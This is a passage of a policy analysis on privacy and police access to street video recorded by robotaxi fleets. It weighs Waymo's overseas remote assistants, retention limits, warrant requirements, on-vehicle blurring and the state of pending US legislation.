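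The outcome would make little difference to someone on an American sidewalk. Waymo designed the Ojai's sensor system so that the company could also use it in other vehicles, including a Hyundai built in Georgia. A Hyundai with those cameras would film the same people, and a San Francisco detective would still send Waymo a warrant for the video. Neither the rule nor the bill limits how long Waymo keeps the video or what police must show to get it. The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno reported that he touched on domestic use at the hearing by asking whether Waymo planned to collect riders' data for targeted advertising, but his bill targets foreign suppliers.

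### Remote assistants in the Philippines

The hearing also revealed that some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Markey (2026), the Democratic senator who had earlier questioned carmakers about location data, had written to Waymo about the assistants the day before, citing safety, national security and privacy. "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles," Peña told him, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. An assistant can suggest a lane or a path, and the car's software decides how to act on the suggestion.

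Seven companies answered Markey's inquiry, and only Waymo used remote assistants overseas. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, roughly half in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

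Waymo's remote assistants check the camera feeds when a trip stops unexpectedly, so live video of American streets almost certainly reaches screens in the Philippines. At the hearing, Peña reportedly also said that Waymo shares no data with anyone outside the United States. He may have meant other companies, such as Geely, rather than Waymo's own assistants, but the video would still leave the country.

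How much of this video leaves the country is unknown, because none of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their remote assistants step in. For example, if each of 3,000 cars needed one minute of help a day, assistants would watch 50 hours of video daily, about half of it in the Philippines. If the cars needed help ten times as often, assistants would watch 500 hours. Either amount is tiny compared with what the fleet records, but it would include many of the confusing moments, such as a crowd or a police cordon, when people might least want to be watched.

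The American rule covers only China and Russia, so it doesn't restrict Waymo's use of remote assistants in other countries. Markey warned that overseas staff could create cybersecurity weaknesses. Waymo responded that its assistants hold driver's licenses and undergo criminal background checks and random drug tests, SFist reported. Those checks are sensible for people who advise a car in traffic, but they don't establish whether an assistant can save a picture, open old recordings or choose which car to watch. Limits on that access matter at least as much as the country the assistant works in. Tesla employees, for example, passed around customers' private videos in an office in San Mateo, California.

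On March 31, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. He wrote in his covering letter about safety, transparency and accountability, including network delays and the assistants' qualifications, but did not mention privacy. The agency could investigate all of this without examining what assistants can do with the video.

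## What rules should bind fleet operators

In the United States, fleet operators largely decide how long to keep street video and what police must show to get it. Civil liberties groups want lawmakers to make those decisions instead. Their arguments concern consent, the reuse of footage, protest and the treatment of different neighborhoods, and each supports somewhat different rules.

### Filming people who never agreed

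Under the consent argument, a company should get people's permission before recording them for its own benefit. Bystanders never give that permission, and they can refuse only by staying off the street. So the recording wrongs them even if nobody misuses the recordings.

San Francisco residents objected to surveillance by driverless cars in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission before it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across the city in August 2023. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 comments filed between February 2020 and that month. One resident wrote that there was "no way to escape them" for anyone who didn't want to be recorded. Another objected to "armies of privately owned security cameras", and a third feared that surveillance data could help other states prosecute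 people who seek abortions.

Nordhoff's software assigned only 42 of 2,283 sentences to data privacy, compared with 76 to dangerous encounters with the cars. But it counted only sentences that contained at least two terms from a preset list. It found none about illegal driving, although residents described cars running red lights and stop signs, so it probably undercounted sentences about privacy too. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how common privacy objections were in the city, because people chose whether to comment and could read earlier comments first.

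No fleet operator could get consent from everyone its cars record, and pedestrians downtown already pass shop cameras, doorbells and tourists' phones that they generally have no right to refuse. Companies and police can reasonably use this argument against a demand for individual consent. It justifies a large archive less well, because a shop's camera covers one doorway, while a fleet collects video of thousands of streets for a single owner. An earlier study that Nordhoff cites suggests that people care about this difference. Its respondents were least uncomfortable with cars capturing images and most uncomfortable with cars being used to track vehicles.

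Letting residents opt out of having their data analyzed, as Nordhoff suggests, would require an operator to recognize them in its video, and so to keep a file of the faces of people who had objected to being filmed. The consent argument better supports limiting what operators do with everyone's footage by default.

### Putting footage to new uses

San Diego installed smart streetlights to help city planners and app developers. Police then regularly used the footage, in some cases to monitor Black Lives Matter protests, according to the Brennan Center. Critics conclude that the public should judge a camera network by every use its archive makes possible, not by its original purpose. A city that welcomes robotaxis may have considered traffic and taxi jobs but not whether it wanted police to have a video archive.

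Police defend their use of this footage by pointing to cases it helped resolve. A passing Waymo recorded a usable clip of the Los Angeles hit-and-run, and in Mesa, Waymo footage led a detective to drop an attempted kidnapping case after she saw no evidence of a crime. Even the Brennan Center, a critic of plate readers, credits them with helping to find an abducted girl in Tennessee and stop a series of random highway shootings in Kansas City. But it also notes that such anecdotes can't replace a thorough assessment of the technology's value, and the same is true of the few known successes with robotaxi video.

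A new use of fleet data can be worth having even if nobody planned it, but critics can fairly demand that someone other than the operator and the police approve it. A judge who reads an application for ten minutes of video from one street can weigh that particular use, whereas a company that reserves the right to comply with any "governmental request" has approved all such uses in advance.

### Whether cameras keep people away from protests

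If people expect police to get video of them at a demonstration, a clinic or a mosque, some may stay away even if they have done nothing illegal. That expectation has some basis. In 2008, Virginia State Police recorded the license plates of people attending rallies for Barack Obama and Sarah Palin. They kept the data for more than three years, until the state's attorney general warned that this would violate state law, the Brennan Center reports.

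The best measurements of how surveillance deters people come from studies of internet use, not of behavior on the street. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Views dropped suddenly, by about 20% to 30% depending on how he treated outliers. Perry and Ammari cite a 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues that found changes in internet searches after the same revelations.

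Penney's design has the advantage of recording what people did rather than what they told a researcher. But it depends on one event that dominated the news for weeks, and page views don't show who stopped reading or why. Reading about al-Qaeda at home is also very different from joining a march, where people expect to be seen and often want to be.

Evidence from surveillance in public places is closer to the subject but harder to interpret. New York police recorded the plates of mosque visitors, and an investigation quoted by the Brennan Center found that this surveillance was "curtailing religious practice, censoring speech and stunting political organizing". The department also sent informants into Muslim communities, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from recording plates and how much from fear of informants. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, whose members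 use plate readers, has warned that the readers can make people more cautious about protest and political activity. This is a notable admission, but it is only a prediction.

Perry and Ammari's drivers, by contrast, seemed resigned to their cars' cameras, but people at a protest may react differently. None of these studies shows whether fewer people join a march because a robotaxi might pass. The size of the protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 doesn't settle the question either, because crowd counts leave out anyone who stayed home for fear of cameras.

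The deterrence argument is therefore plausible but unproven for robotaxis. If it is right, a rule must be public and believable to reassure protesters.

### Which neighborhoods police search

People in a heavily recorded neighborhood are more likely to end up in an investigation than people who behave the same way elsewhere. An investigation cited by the Brennan Center found that plate readers in Oakland were mostly in Black and Latino neighborhoods, although most car-related crime happened in other places. Police usually say that they put cameras where the crime is. The center replies that the label "high crime" partly reflects where police made arrests in the past.

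Robotaxi fleets may film rich neighborhoods more than poor ones because companies send cars where people pay for rides, though O'Keeffe and colleagues found only weak links between taxi coverage and income. Police choose which video to request, so they could request mostly video of poor neighborhoods even if the fleet covered the city evenly. Nobody outside the companies and police departments can check whether this happens without a record of the places named in requests.

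### Records that operators and crash victims need

The companies' best argument is that their cameras protect the people they film. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) spoke to a Senate committee on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Uber and Aurora. He said that Waymo had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 8.04 for human drivers on the city's surface streets. These figures are a strong reason to allow cameras on the cars and let engineers study what goes wrong, but they don't show that engineers need months of ordinary video with recognizable faces.

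People injured in a crash may need the video as much as the company does. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, gives senators two examples of what can happen when a company controls the evidence.

His first example is the 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists video of that collision, but it did not show or mention that its own robotaxi had then dragged the woman about 20 feet. Cruise later paid a criminal fine.

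The other crash happened in 2019, when a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash. An independent expert then recovered the data from a part of the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it also had a copy on its servers. The jury's award included $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could sue in court only because they were not Tesla customers bound to arbitration.

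Smith wants data that victims can obtain and independent experts can verify, and he also wants limits on what police can get. These aims can conflict, though he doesn't present them that way. A woman hit in a crosswalk needs the original video, including the faces of witnesses who could testify for her, while the witnesses might want the company to blur their faces and delete the file. A short retention period could also destroy evidence of the company's own fault, and routine blurring would give the company an innocent explanation for handing over an altered recording.

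Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating crashes separately. After a collision, the car would lock the original video and compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone changes it. The operator could release the video to the people involved, their lawyers and safety investigators, but not use it for anything else. This would not help people in an accident that a robotaxi merely drove past, because the car might not detect it.

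### A warrant for all footage

The Brennan Center wants police to get a warrant before they search stored license plate data, except in emergencies, and lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation have proposed a similar rule. Such a rule for fleets would bar operators from giving police any recording until a judge had found probable cause. Smith argues more generally that companies' resistance to government requests is "a matter of corporate policy when it should instead be universal public policy".

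The rule would take up police time, and they would probably give up on some minor cases, as they did after several hit-and-runs involving Waymos around Phoenix. It would also make it harder for a company to report a crime against itself. Serve Robotics, for example, could not have emailed police the video of two men trying to steal its robot. An exception for the operator's own losses seems reasonable if it covers only the incident. Otherwise a company whose robots are often vandalized could hand over video almost every day.

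A warrant requirement alone would have changed nothing in the Yusufi murder case, because police had a warrant for hours of video. The law would also have to limit such warrants to the streets and minutes for which police have evidence that a car was present. The detectives in that case had such evidence.

Techdirt praised Waymo's public stance in 2025 but predicted that police might challenge it in court. It expected them to cite the third-party doctrine and the automobile exception, which lets officers with probable cause search a vehicle without a warrant. The exception is a poor fit for video on a company's server, because one of its main justifications is that a car can drive away. Legislators could avoid this dispute by requiring a warrant even where the Constitution does not.

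### A fixed retention limit

For plate readers, the Brennan Center recommends promptly discarding scans that match no hot list, or at least limiting retention to a period "on the scale of days, not months". It cites an audit finding that 99.9% of the plate images stored by Los Angeles police showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when scanned. The share of a robotaxi's archive that is useful to police is probably even smaller, because nobody has selected the material for police work.

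It is hard to choose how many days operators should be allowed to keep footage. The Chandler detective drafted his warrant to Waymo 25 days after a driver hit the cyclist. Under a 30-day limit he would have had five days left to get the clip, but a seven-day limit would have erased it before he asked. The clip showed only an illegible plate, so losing it would have mattered little, but a short limit might erase a legible plate in another case.

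A short limit on how long operators keep footage would hinder fewer investigations if police could send preservation requests. A detective who spots a robotaxi in a doorbell video could tell the company that same day to keep its footage, and apply for a warrant later. Lawmakers would have to extend the current rule on these requests to fleet operators.

A deletion deadline could still destroy footage needed by people who come forward late, or who learn only months later that someone has accused them. The law could require operators to preserve cabin footage of a trip at the rider's request, since riders know when they were in the car. This would help bystanders less, because they usually don't know that a car filmed them. Developers would also lose some rare scenes, unless they picked those scenes out before the deadline and removed the people.

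### Processing in the car

Curran and colleagues recommended obscuring people before images leave the vehicle, and China already requires anonymization at that point. An American rule could require cars to blur faces and plates before any upload. The operator would never hold the originals, so neither police with a warrant nor hackers could get them from its servers.

In two San Francisco burglary cases, police asked Waymo for video without its usual blurring. Under this rule, Waymo would have had only blurred video to give them. The rule would also have erased the plate number that Waymo reportedly gave police after the fatal motorcycle collision in Tempe. If the rule had an exception for crashes, the car would have kept the unblurred video, because the motorcycle hit the Waymo itself.

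If Uber is right that its partners need to see faces, requiring cars to blur them might slow the development of safer software, so lawmakers could first ask for measurements of that effect. The blurring software would miss some faces, and even a well-blurred picture can reveal who someone is. Blurring faces in the car therefore makes a retention limit less urgent but doesn't replace it.

### No face or plate recognition

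One of the San Francisco commenters complained of being "constantly scanned and analyzed" on the street. A ban on recognition would allow a car to detect a pedestrian but not identify them, and would forbid the operator to build an index of license plates. Uber already prohibits its partners by contract from identifying people in its road video, and Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition, so the ban would require little change from these companies today.

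Under this rule, police could not use a robotaxi archive for a search like the one that led them to the Brown University gunman. Supporters of the ban have to accept that it might someday let a killer stay free for longer. The benefit is that police could not use the archive to follow a person across the city, though they could still use it to look at a particular place.

A ban that applied only to operators would be easy to get around, because police could run the software on their own copies of the footage. The Brennan Center describes how New York police combine 20,000 cameras and plate readers with face and object detection. So the restriction would have to apply to the footage wherever it went. It should still let a person read a plate in a crash video, so that the footage can help identify a hit-and-run driver.

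### No live access for police

Live viewing was the issue in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's lawsuit against San Francisco police and in Chris Gilliard's question about Serve's robots. A rule against live access would bar operators from giving police a live video feed or sending vehicles to observe someone for them. No robotaxi operator is publicly known to offer either service, so lawmakers could act before police departments come to depend on them.

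Live video can help in an emergency, and might have shown the officers in San Mateo that the gun was a toy. An exception for immediate danger could allow access to one vehicle's feed for as long as the danger lasted and require a record of who watched.

The rule would not have stopped Waymo from calling the police, because its staff did so on their own initiative. But it would have to cover employees who watch at an officer's request. Otherwise police could have an employee describe over the phone what officers weren't allowed to watch themselves.

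### Notice and request counts

An operator can't notify bystanders of a police request without first identifying them. According to the Brennan Center, drivers whose plates are logged by privately owned license plate readers similarly get neither notice nor a chance to object when the reader's owner shares the data with police.

Public notice would avoid this problem. After a delay, the operator or the court would post the streets and times covered by each request, and how much video police received. California already publishes reports on some warrants that have no identified target. If this rule had applied in 2021, people living near the scene of the Yusufi murder could have learned about the hours of footage without waiting for Bloomberg's reporters to go through court records. The delay would have to be long enough to avoid warning a suspect, and the notice should not be precise enough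 to reveal a victim's address.

Regular counts of requests for video would show the pattern across many cases. Perry and Ammari call for binding transparency requirements for carmakers. For fleet operators, a useful report would list requests in each city by crime and type of legal process, the number the company refused, and the hours of video it released. Companies must track most of this anyway to answer the requests, so reporting it would add little work. The report could group cities with only one or two requests to avoid exposing an investigation.

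Such a report for 2025 could have confirmed or refuted Gizmodo's claim that police had used Waymo footage in protest investigations.

### Outside audits

The Brennan Center wants police to log each search of old plate data, with the officer's name and the crime under investigation, and to face regular audits of who has access. It also proposes checking whether searches disproportionately target particular communities or protests. An auditor of a fleet operator could check police requests for the same patterns, and could test whether the company deletes video on schedule.

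Operators should also monitor their staff, since Tesla employees have shared customers' videos. A log of every clip employees opened might have exposed those who browsed without a reason, but it would not have caught someone who took a screenshot of a clip assigned to them for labeling.

Audits cost money, and they let another group of people look at private video. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to find fewer problems. Even an honest auditor depends on what people write in the log, as the blank case fields in Riverside County showed.

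### What American law requires now

No federal law deals specifically with street video from autonomous vehicles. The main bill on these vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, passed a House panel 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Its data provisions are about crashes. According to PolicyRisk, manufacturers would have to report a covered crash within 30 days, or within 10 days of learning about it, and report each quarter how far their cars had driven with the automated system on. State transportation agencies would get timely access to the data, and the public would get a version with privacy limits.

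Critics consider even the bill's crash reporting too weak. Testifying on a draft in January, Brooks (2026) objected that it required less reporting than the federal road safety agency already did and would let manufacturers hide the details of crashes. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) offers a revised text with six sections. One concerns the security of connected vehicles, but no section title mentions privacy or police access.

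The industry wants Congress to require privacy plans. In his testimony, Farrah proposed that manufacturers explain how they collect, use, share and store personal information, and notify "vehicle owners or occupants", but he did not mention bystanders. A company could also satisfy such a requirement with a plan to keep street video as long as it liked.

The bill would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Smith lists a dozen questions raised by the wording of this provision, including whether states could still require the companies to have something like a driver's license, and he expects years of litigation. A state that limited how long robotaxi operators could keep video might be drawn into that litigation. A law covering every company that films the street from a vehicle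 would probably be safer, because a general privacy law looks less like regulation of autonomous vehicles.

Two related measures have more support in the House. A committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1 (Fleet Maintenance, *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*). The act includes privacy safeguards for survivors of abuse who use connected cars, a much narrower concern than street video. It is supposed to become part of a large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which has its own national framework for driverless trucks. Another committee passed that bill 62–2 in May (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, 2026). In November, opponents were still petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New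 Transportation Bill*, 2026). Congress will have to start again on any of these bills it has not passed by early January.

Farrah counts 26 states with laws on deploying autonomous vehicles. The common themes he lists are permission to operate, traffic rules, insurance, and procedures for police and other emergency responders. Video retention is not among them. Under California's Senate Bill 1246, the state will penalize companies whose robotaxis block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The bill addresses a complaint that many San Franciscans made to the utilities commission, but it does not address complaints about cameras.

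Local politicians have also had other priorities. In Washington, D.C., a bill to allow autonomous vehicles stalled in a council committee in November amid arguments over jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). A city that has not yet allowed the cars has more bargaining power than one with thousands of regular riders, so this would be a good time for D.C. to ask for a retention limit.

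### What companies can promise and what needs a law

An operator could adopt much of this program tomorrow, but some parts are beyond its power:

| Rule | What an operator can do alone | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant for all footage | Refuse informal requests and contest subpoenas | Make a warrant compulsory, and keep footage obtained without one out of court |
| Retention limit | Delete video early | Stop the next management from keeping it longer |
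| Processing in the car | Blur before uploading | Make competitors do the same |
| No recognition | Not use the software, and bind partners by contract | Bind police who have a copy |
| No live access | Offer police no feed | Forbid police to demand one |
| Notice | Tell customers, unless a court forbids it | Limit secrecy orders and require public notices |
| Request counts | Publish its own | Make every company count in the same way |
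| Outside audits | Hire an auditor | Guarantee the auditor's independence and access |

Public promises have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, as Senators Wyden and Markey asked it to do with carmakers. But a company can avoid this risk by promising very little. Waymo's promise on retention, for example, is so vague that the company could keep video for a week or for years.

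Companies also tend to give people only the rights that their state guarantees. When Perry and Ammari had drivers try to retrieve their cars' data, only one, a Californian, succeeded. She was surprised by how detailed her records were, showing when each door had opened and how fast she had driven, second by second. The researchers attribute the other drivers' failure to geographic restrictions and want everyone to have the same access. Bystanders would have trouble using such a right, as British residents already do, because they must know when and where a car filmed them.

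An operator can make a promise harder to break by changing its technology, as Google did when it moved Location History to people's phones. A robotaxi company could do the same by having its cars blur the faces they record. But it could turn the blurring off with a software update, and nobody on the sidewalk would notice. A law to prevent that would need inspectors who could examine the software. Smith told the senators that the federal road safety agency's automated driving team is smaller than the staff of a single McDonald's, so the agency would struggle to supply those inspectors at present.
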